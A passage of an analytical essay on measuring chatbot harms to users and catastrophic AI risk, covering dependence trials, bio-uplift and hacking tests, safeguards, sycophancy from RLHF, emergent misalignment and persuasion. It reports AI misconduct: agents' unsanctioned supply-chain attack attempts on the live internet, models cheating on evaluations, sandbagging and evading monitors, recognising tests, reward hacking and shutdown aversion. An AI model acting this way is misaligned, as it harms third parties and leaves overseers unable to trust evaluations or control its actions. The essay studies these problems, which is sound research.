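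2. After several months they compare the two groups' emotional dependence, using questionnaires and also observable behaviour, such as how often people see their friends.
3. If people with the altered version are less dependent, the researchers have evidence that the requests cause some of the dependence.
4. Developers can then count such requests in each new model's replies and treat the count as a proxy for the risk of dependence.

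Microsoft's detector could already do the counting in the last step, but it lacks the evidence from the first three steps. Removing a suspect behaviour from an existing product is also easier to defend ethically than exposing people to a new danger, since nobody in the study would be worse off than an ordinary user.

The trial of ChatGPT suggests why human studies are needed. A grader who assumed that warmth leads to dependence would have marked down the expressive voice, which did better than text once the researchers adjusted for time spent. The assumption might still hold over a longer period or with lonelier people, but that needs to be tested.

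A validated proxy can also stop working. It would have been tested on particular users and a particular model, and might not work for teenagers or for a chatbot that remembers years of conversation. Once a company trains its models to reduce the count, they may keep people attached in ways that the count doesn't include, such as ending every reply with a question that is hard to ignore. Researchers would need to repeat the human study from time to time, particularly after a major change to the product.

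### Access to the data

Outsiders can do little of this work without the companies' help. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that developers hold the most complete records of how people use chatbots, while public collections contain only conversations that people chose to share. OpenAI graded its own model and estimated the prevalence of distress among its own users. Anthropic's researchers studied the company's own chatbot, and OpenAI staff helped run the 2025 trial. The companies deserve some credit for publishing results that could embarrass them, but outsiders cannot check whether different definitions of "severe" or "attachment" would have produced much higher figures.

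Privacy is a good reason not to hand over millions of intimate conversations, but it doesn't rule out independent checks. Anthropic's study produced its statistics without its researchers reading through the conversations. A company could let outside researchers supply their own definitions, apply them using the same kind of system and receive only the totals. Researchers could learn more by asking users for permission to link their records to regular questionnaires. Ibrahim and colleagues cite one study that combined ChatGPT logs with surveys of the same users, and OpenAI staff co-wrote that study too.

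## Measuring catastrophic risk

Researchers can follow chatbot users over time, but no AI-assisted pandemic has happened for them to study. Even a company that catches a suspicious user seldom learns what that person would have done next. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which working scientists had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, the company said the cases were evidence of what its models can do, but could not show that anyone would ever use this ability to make a weapon. Anthropic banned the accounts but couldn't say whether the scientists intended harm.

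Researchers measure separate links in the chain of events that a threat model describes. They test whether a model can do a dangerous task, how much it helps a person do one, whether it does harmful things that nobody requested, and how well its safeguards hold. For a novice to carry out a biological attack with a model's help, the model must be capable, it must give the novice real help, and a safeguard must fail. An attack by an AI agent acting on its own requires no human attacker, but the agent must have both the capability and the propensity to attack.

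### Capability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking ability by telling models to take over simulated company networks. One simulation has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version had succeeded in six of ten. That increase could easily be luck, but the newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before.

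Neither network had active defenders. AISI then spent five months building a harder one, called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI announced that two models had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Even a perfect score leaves the true success rate uncertain, because a model that succeeds 78 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

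The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI switched off the models' safeguards, that no security staff were watching the network, and that a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results, so AISI treats the result as a minimum estimate of what they can do. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. The two statements are compatible because AISI's is about the models' ability and the Centre's is about what would happen on a real network.

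Capability tests can quickly become too easy. Mythos Preview completed all the longest tasks in the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s set of narrower hacking problems, so those tasks could no longer measure how much better the next model was. Scores can also overstate skill when a model finds a shortcut that a real target would not offer. *Updates on AISI's work* lists a July 2026 finding that models cheated in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations.

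### Uplift

A capable model may still be of little use to a beginner who can't ask the right questions or act on the answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest public test of this in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of the time. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main outcome was whether they completed three core tasks that represent part of the process of making a virus.

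Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). If two more people with language models had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate.

The success rate with a model was 0.79 times the rate with the internet alone. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6 per cent of novices can succeed with the internet alone, this means that between about 1.6 and 17 per cent could succeed with a model's help. The result is therefore compatible with models seriously hindering novices, making no difference, or more than doubling their chances.

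The researchers chose the size of the trial by assuming success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them, far higher than the rates they saw. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

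The other results lean slightly towards uplift. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks in one statistical analysis, the researchers estimated that language models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) They designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

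The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, such as a tenfold increase, for these novices and these models. It is much weaker evidence about a determined attacker with years to practise, or about later models. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which could be the hardest steps for an attacker. But the models ran without safety classifiers, so an ordinary user might have received less help. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that watching someone do laboratory work can teach a beginner things that written instructions don't.

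### Propensity

Testers measure propensity by giving a model a permitted task and checking whether it does something harmful along the way. The AI Security Institute reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install.

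OpenAI's own testing gave a more reassuring result. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both results could be right, because ordinary coding seldom gives a model any reason to attack someone, whereas a simulation built to test for attacks may. A propensity rate measured in one situation may therefore be a poor guide to a model's behaviour in others.

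Such behaviour also occurs outside simulations. Over four days in July 2026, agents that the AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. AISI's technical paper, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, counts 19 instances across 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. In the most serious, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and contacted the maintainer of a public project as part of an attempted supply-chain attack. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. The count therefore can't show how often the public versions would behave this way.

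### Safeguards

The simplest measure of a safeguard is the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of adversarial requests for help with cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent.

But an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI therefore also runs tests in which a model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of *n* attempts. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 per cent chance of success, the safeguard would hold through ten attempts only 41 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from each reply. OpenAI runs these tests without the additional classifiers that protect the public product, so the product should be harder to defeat.

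AISI has also measured how long its specialists take to find a general way round a model's safety rules. That time rose roughly 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system tested was still vulnerable. Expert time is a useful measure because it approximates the effort an attack would take. However, if someone publishes a method, the next attacker could need almost no effort.

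Developers also need to measure the share of their models' use that each safeguard covers, because a safeguard gives no protection when it is switched off. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's biological classifiers were inactive for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Contractors are probably less likely to be attackers than members of the public, but even a perfect test of the classifiers' accuracy would have missed this gap.

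### From test results to a decision

Anthropic uses two levels of chemical and biological capability to decide how much protection a model needs. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's definitions, a model has reached the lower level, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known kinds of weapons and use them. The higher level, CB-2, concerns novel weapons.

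Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran automated tests and had experts and non-experts probe the model. It concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. In September 2026 it ran a range of evaluations on Claude Opus 5.5 and found only modest differences from Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses the company considered disqualifying for CB-2, and that these weaknesses limited the model's ability to replace scarce human experts. Anthropic therefore classed it as CB-1 but not CB-2.

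This decision required judgement at several points, starting with the wording of the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 used to describe a model that assists "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", but now requires one that could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to meet, because a model can help a team a great deal without being able to replace world-leading specialists. In June 2026 the company judged that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but still placed it below CB-2. It admitted that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

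People also have to interpret the test results. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that Anthropic's decision depended mostly on the model's failure to show strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated advice when people tested it. No answer key can settle how good a model's strategic judgement must be for it to substitute for an expert. Automated tests are more objective, but *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's evaluation of Mythos Preview, notes that the model had already reached the top of many of them.

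Comparing each model with the previous one can miss a gradual increase in danger, because the tenth model could be far more dangerous than the first even if each differed only modestly from the one before. Anthropic partly guards against this by checking whether particular weaknesses remain, as well as whether the new model scores higher.

The developer usually makes the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Those leaders also have to consider competitors and revenue. A developer can limit the harm from a wrong decision by taking more precautions than its rules require. Anthropic did this with Opus 5.5, which it released with the same expanded biological safeguards as its Fable 5 models.

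### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose a developer runs *n* independent trials of a model and sees no disastrous failure. If the true chance of failure in each trial is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure.

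| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 3 in 100 | About 3 million |
| 1,000 | About 3 in 1,000 | About 300,000 |
| 54,000 | About 1 in 18,000 | About 5,600 |
| 3,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000,000 | About 100 |

OpenAI's simulation had about as many tasks as the third row. It produced flags, but even zero flags could not have ruled out thousands of failures in wide use. After a single failure, the upper bound is about 4.7/*n*, so the developer would need 4.7 million trials instead of three million to reach the target.

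Repeating 1,000 scenarios 3,000 times each would not count as three million independent trials, because a model might fail only in a situation that none of the scenarios contained. The testers also have to notice every failure. If their monitoring software catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. In September 2026 OpenAI amended its account of Astra's alignment tests to say that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

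The rule works better for accidents than for deliberate attacks. An agent doing office work meets situations more or less as they come, but an attacker searches for the one request in a million that works and then uses it repeatedly.

### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in tests as it would in use. This may be false if the model has evaluation awareness, meaning it can tell when someone is testing it. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it put an open-source agent in a closed test environment and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its safety argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

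Suppose that a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 10 per cent show how it would behave in ordinary use, so three million clean trials provide only as much evidence as 300,000, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean trials can show how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

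A model could also hide a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly on tests, which is known as sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform without being caught. This shows that Astra can sandbag, but not that it habitually does. Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Claude Opus 4.6 by having a model grade 1,000 transcripts of its dangerous-capability tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objects that such checks rely on the deception appearing in the tested model's visible reasoning. His objection is stronger now that OpenAI has found Astra less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

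A model can also look worse because it believes it is being tested. AISI is unsure how far Mythos 5 realised in July that it was dealing with real people. If it thought they were characters in an exercise, its actions may make it seem more willing to deceive real people than it is, though a model that mistakes real people for characters would be dangerous anyway.

Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from real work, as OpenAI did with its coding tasks. They can also monitor models after release, when there is no test for the model to recognise. OpenAI now does this whenever Astra uses tools for outside customers. But monitoring can detect a harmful action only once the model has begun to plan or carry it out.

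### The two kinds of measurement compared

Outsiders can check some measurements of catastrophic risk more easily than measurements of harm to users, because AISI can run a hacking test without seeing anyone's private conversations. But nobody can compare the results of a laboratory trial with real attacks, whereas researchers could test whether a count of flattering replies predicts users' later dependence.

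| | Harm to users through conversation | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| What is counted | Bad replies, signs of distress or attachment, and questionnaire scores | Dangerous tasks completed, extra success with a model's help, unrequested harmful actions, and safeguards defeated |
| Unit | A reply, a conversation, or a user in a given week | A test run, a trial participant, or an hour of expert effort |
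| Baseline | An earlier model, or similar people with a different chatbot or none | An earlier model, people with only the internet, or the time a human expert needs |
| Main source of error | Selection, because distressed people may seek out chatbots | Extrapolation from a few links to a whole disaster, made worse if models recognise tests |
| Who holds the data | Mostly the companies, with some logs and survey answers from users | Companies, government testers and a few research groups, which may withhold dangerous details |

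## Whether progress on one kind of harm helps with the other

Even if the two kinds of harm need different measurements, there is still a case for one research programme, because a discovery about one might help with the other. There are three reasons to expect this. Both kinds of harm may come from the same faults in training, both may depend on the same abilities, such as persuasion, or harm to many individual users may add up to a catastrophe. The evidence is strongest for shared training faults and weakest for individual harms adding up to a catastrophe.

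### How training on approval produces sycophancy

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use human ratings to train a chatbot. Raters pick the better of two replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to score any reply. Developers then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies more often. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains mathematically how a small bias in the comparisons can grow into a large one in the chatbot.

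Suppose a user states a false belief, and the chatbot can either agree or correct it. Under the most widely used formula, the gap between two replies' scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. If 73 per cent of raters prefer the agreeing reply, it scores about one point more than the correction, because ln(0.73/0.27) is almost 1. In an idealised version of the last step, training changes the chance of each reply like this:

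new probability ∝ old probability × eᵝʳ

Here *r* is the reply's score and β is how hard the developer pushes the chatbot towards high scores. The danger is greatest where the chatbot is unsure. If the original chatbot agreed with the false belief 30 per cent of the time, β = 1 would raise that to 54 per cent and β = 2 to 76 per cent. If it was confident of the right answer and agreed only 1 per cent of the time, β = 1 would raise that to just under 3 per cent.

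This doesn't always happen when most raters prefer agreement. If 60 per cent prefer the agreeing reply in nine comparisons out of ten, but 99 per cent prefer the correction in the tenth, the correction scores slightly higher on average. This is because a near-unanimous preference implies a much larger gap in score than a narrow majority does.

Raters may favour replies that agree with the user because agreement feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that shared mistakes matter most when the person who wrote the question also rates the replies, but they have not tested this.

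They did test their main prediction, using factual questions to which they added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge. For each question they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing replies scored higher on average for 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When the researchers generated new replies and kept only the highest-scoring ones, endorsement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Training on approval therefore often makes a chatbot more truthful, but in a large minority of cases it makes the chatbot more likely to endorse a user's mistake. That minority could be larger for claims like Allan Brooks's formula, which few raters could check.

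Removing flattering examples from the training data may not be enough to prevent sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes it emerging from seemingly harmless data in a realistic training process. Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the chatbot's score during training whenever it agrees with a false belief. This requires software to detect such agreement, and if the software is imperfect, the chatbot may learn to flatter in ways the software doesn't detect.

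### The same gap in loss of control

Sycophancy arises because developers reward approval, which they can measure but which differs from what they want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of research, classes sycophancy as a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers intended. Similarly, an agent rewarded for passing a test may learn to tamper with the test instead of doing the task. METR's account of the July break-in, in which the agents seemed mostly focused on how their test scored them, fits this pattern. Paul Christiano fears that the same gap between what developers reward and what they intend could lead agents to learn to undermine human control.

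*Institutional AI* (2026) cites earlier tests in which greater model size and more RLHF could increase both sycophancy and aversion to being shut down. This is consistent with a common cause, but two behaviours can increase together for different reasons. Writing that one would rather not be shut down is also not the same as trying to prevent it.

Harms that share a general cause of this kind may still need different remedies. Better raters would make a chatbot less flattering, but they wouldn't help with an agent whose reward comes from a program that checks whether its code runs. Shapira and colleagues point out that when such a program rewards bad behaviour, somebody has specified the check wrongly. A reward model that favours flattery, however, may accurately reflect what people chose. Developers can't correct people's liking for agreement the way they can correct a faulty check. Methods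 for detecting when any model is exploiting its reward are more likely to help with both problems.

### Training on narrow bad examples

Jan Betley and colleagues found more direct evidence of a connection in 2025. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training, known as fine-tuning, on computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, telling users to electrocute themselves and calling for the eradication of humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

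Later experiments used the sort of advice people ask chatbots for. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Turner and colleagues produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested counterfeiting to a user who needed money quickly. Training on correct advice did not cause broad misalignment, so the extra training alone was not the cause. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which is worrying because subtle errors are harder to filter out.

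Researchers disagree about why this happens. One theory is that a model has already learned to imitate malicious characters, and the bad examples strengthen that tendency. Another is that behaving badly in general is easier for a model to learn than behaving badly on only one subject.

Domingues and colleagues tested whether different kinds of bad behaviour rise together. They fine-tuned eight publicly available models on each of 13 datasets and excluded test questions on the subject of the training. They expressed each change as a share of the room a behaviour had left to rise:

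(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A score of 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. If a model's deceptive replies rose from 50 to 75 per cent, its score would be 0.5. These are the average scores for five of the eight models:

| Model | Deception | Sycophancy | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.176 |
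| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.446 | 0.127 | 0.080 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.024 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Ministral had the largest increase of the eight models in every column, which suggests some common weakness. But Gemma-3-4B became much more deceptive while its sycophancy hardly changed, so a developer who tested only for sycophancy would have missed the deception. Dangerous replies about weapons increased least. Qwen barely changed, possibly because its unusual design meant that the fine-tuning method reached less of the model.

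One dataset was used to train models to be sycophantic, so it offers direct evidence on whether harm to users is linked to other dangers. The models' average score across other behaviours was 0.33, so teaching them to flatter also made them worse in other ways. This is some of the best evidence for a shared cause, but it shows only that training a model to have one fault can cause others, not that making a chatbot less sycophantic would also make it less likely to deceive its developers or help an attacker.

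The scores have weaknesses. Language models did the grading, and the researchers trained each combination of model and dataset only once. The trained models' replies also became less coherent, and Ministral lost some of its general ability, which could explain part of its apparent misalignment.

It is harder to say what these results mean for public chatbots, because developers do not train them on bad advice alone. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers mixed bad advice with an equal amount of ordinary chat, and only one of the six resulting models became significantly misaligned. But adding ordinary data may hide the problem instead of removing it. *Knowingly Wrong* cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which models trained on such mixed data passed general tests but still misbehaved on prompts that resembled their training. It also cites a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in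 which misalignment arose from reward hacking in production training, which is much closer to what companies do. Developers therefore have good reason to test for emergent misalignment, but these experiments can't show how common it is in the chatbots people use.

### Persuasion in private and in public

Persuasion is the clearest example of an ability that could cause both kinds of harm, although OpenAI no longer tracks it among its most severe risks. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, before and after exchanging messages with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. They were not told which it was. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a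 non-political topic.

Most groups of human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research.

| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
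| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 to 14, depending on the experiment |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false.

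In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised an extra 21.3 pence per person and professional canvassers an extra 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or the effect on donations.

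A chatbot that can produce 37 claims in favour of a policy could also produce claims supporting a user's conspiracy theory, or argue for a political campaign in thousands of conversations at once. Hackenburg and colleagues add that a misaligned AI might persuade the people responsible for auditing it. One test of persuasive ability could therefore inform research on delusion, mass manipulation and loss of control.

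The other conditions needed to cause harm differ between the two cases. A campaign has to reach people and hold their attention, whereas these participants were paid to take part in conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. A companion chatbot already has its user's attention, often for hours. It could also exploit affection or guilt, which the policy experiments were not designed to test. The evidence for a shared ability is strong for short political conversations but much weaker for emotionally manipulating a lonely user.

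The UK's AI Security Institute, which funded the study, does not allow most of the transcripts to be shared. They often contain personal data, and someone could use transcripts labelled with their results to train a more persuasive model. A joint programme would have to protect a dataset like this from both risks.

### Small losses that add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that an existential catastrophe can be gradual as well as sudden. In what she calls the decisive hypothesis, a single overwhelming event, such as a superintelligence escaping human control, destroys humanity or its prospects. In the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. She thinks the accumulative hypothesis can reconcile views of AI risk that seem incompatible, because the harms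 that critics call more urgent would also be steps towards the catastrophe.

In Kasirzadeh's account of the process, a disturbance begins in one place, spreads through connected systems and grows as its effects reinforce each other. Once it passes a critical threshold, even a small further shock can transform the whole system. Her example is an imagined 2040 in which AI assistants serve as advisers and companions, personalised propaganda has made public debate almost impossible, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025.

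She does not estimate where the threshold lies or how long the process would take. Her scenario also includes engineered pathogens and attacks on power grids, so it gives little idea of how much damage manipulation or dependence on chatbots would do on its own.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a related argument in 2025, which they called "gradual disempowerment". Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less need to respond to what people want. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it, but humanity could permanently lose its influence over the future, even if no AI tries to seize power.

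This argument is mainly about AI replacing people, not chatbots damaging people's judgement. The two could still be connected, because people who get used to deferring to a chatbot might be slower to object when an institution stops listening to them.

### From individuals to society

Harm to users could add up to a catastrophe only if it affected many people, lasted, damaged how they act together, and outpaced society's efforts to correct it.

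Anthropic found severe potential to distort a user's beliefs in only about one conversation in 1,300, so any large effect across users would have to come mostly from milder cases. Persuasion experiments give some idea of how long milder effects last. The AI's effect on opinions shrank by about 85 per cent within months, to 1.9 points on a 100-point scale. If a chatbot moved one voter in ten by that much, average opinion would shift by about 0.2 points. But real users keep returning to their chatbots, and Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

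Sycophancy also doesn't push everyone's opinions in the same direction. A flattering chatbot would encourage both a man who thinks vaccines are poison and a woman who thinks they cure everything, so their average opinion might not move, but compromise between them could become harder. A company that trained its chatbot to promote one view would be a more obvious danger to elections, but that would be deliberate mass persuasion rather than an accumulation of private delusions.

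Society has ways to correct individual errors. Brooks, for example, gave up his belief after consulting a rival chatbot. Such checks could weaken if everyone relied on the same few models. The studies of chatbot users described so far, however, measure individuals or their conversations, not the decisions of courts, parliaments or companies.

Researchers could test part of this step without waiting for society to change, by giving some committees a flattering AI assistant and others a blunt one, then comparing how often each group noticed a mistake planted in its briefing papers. The accumulative argument would look weaker if groups corrected most of the errors that the assistant encouraged in their members. If groups made those errors worse, people who cared only about catastrophe would have a better reason to study chatbot users.

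### Safeguards that help only one side

Many safeguards have no obvious use beyond the harm they were designed for. A filter that blocks instructions for growing a pathogen would not have helped Brooks, and a reminder to take a break would not stop a novice from making a weapon.

An experiment on warmth suggests that the faults can be separate too. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot's replies in 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations, then asked the models questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

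The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. Two models trained on cold versions of the same replies did between 3 points worse and 13 points better than the originals, so the warmth seems to have caused the errors. The later journal version has a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

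The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did, so a developer who tested only refusals would have missed that they had become less reliable for sad users. This is good evidence against assuming that one kind of test covers both harms.

By contrast, Cheung and Yang (2026) found in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* that training for warmth also made models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. The two findings may be compatible, because a model could keep refusing plain requests and still become easier to trick. Cheung and Yang also ask whether the training examples caused this, and propose examples in which the user is disagreeable and the chatbot stays warm while calming things down.

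Resistance to such tricks is one of the more promising remedies for both kinds of harm. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list it among the technical problems that matter for both present and future systems. A suicidal teenager and a would-be attacker might both claim to be writing a novel, and the same defence could work in both cases. It would not help a user like Brooks, who wasn't trying to trick anyone.

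Computer security methods may also help detect slow harm. Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* compares this harm with intrusions in which hackers keep each action small to avoid detection. Software that looks for a pattern across many harmless-looking steps could in principle help find both, though it would need different warning signs for each.

### Remedies that conflict

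A remedy for one harm can make another worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute studied methods that train a model to agree with itself when it answers the same question in different ways. Developers like these methods because they need few human labels. Africa and Mani tried seven of them on 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave.

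The consistency training methods generally reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but increased sycophancy. One method, in which a model revises its own first draft, reduced reward hacking in about 80 per cent of runs and emergent misalignment in about three-quarters. No method reduced sycophancy in more than 42 per cent of runs. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes faults that appear only in some versions of an answer and reinforces those that appear in all of them. If a model flatters the user whatever the wording of the question, the training would then strengthen the habit.

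The sycophancy test was narrow, covering only whether a model would confirm a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. It is still the clearest experimental evidence of a conflict between the two agendas. If a company used consistency training to make its agents easier to control, the training could also make its chatbot more flattering.

Making a chatbot less warm might reduce one harm to its users but increase another. The experiment on warm replies suggests that a cooler chatbot would make fewer mistakes and agree with fewer false beliefs, which might reduce delusion. But in the four-week ChatGPT trial, a caring voice led to less dependence than plain text for the same amount of use, so a colder chatbot might increase dependence. It might also drive away someone in a crisis who has nobody else to talk to.

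Monitoring helps both agendas but reduces privacy. A company has to keep and connect old conversations to catch an attacker who spreads his questions over several weeks, or to notice a delusion growing over a similar period. Users who know that software scans their messages, and that staff may call the police, may stop confiding in the chatbot. OpenAI's figures imply that about 1.35 million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If closer monitoring led one in 20 of them to stay silent, the chatbot would lose the chance to direct 67,500 people a week to help.

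The one-in-20 figure is invented, and the true figure could be close to zero or much higher. Companies could reduce the harm from monitoring by using software that reports only totals, as Anthropic did in its study, but they couldn't use totals to identify a particular person who is about to hurt someone. Companies could also survey users before and after a change in monitoring to ask whether they had held back anything they would otherwise have told the chatbot.

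## Whether the two agendas compete, and how organisations combine them

Most studies and safeguards help with only one kind of harm, so somebody has to decide how much to spend on each. Critics who say the two agendas compete could mean they compete for public attention, for staff and money, or for laws. Researchers have tested the claim about attention in experiments. The evidence on staff and money is much weaker because it comes mostly from leaked documents, news reports and companies' own statements.

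### Public attention

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would be the same across groups.

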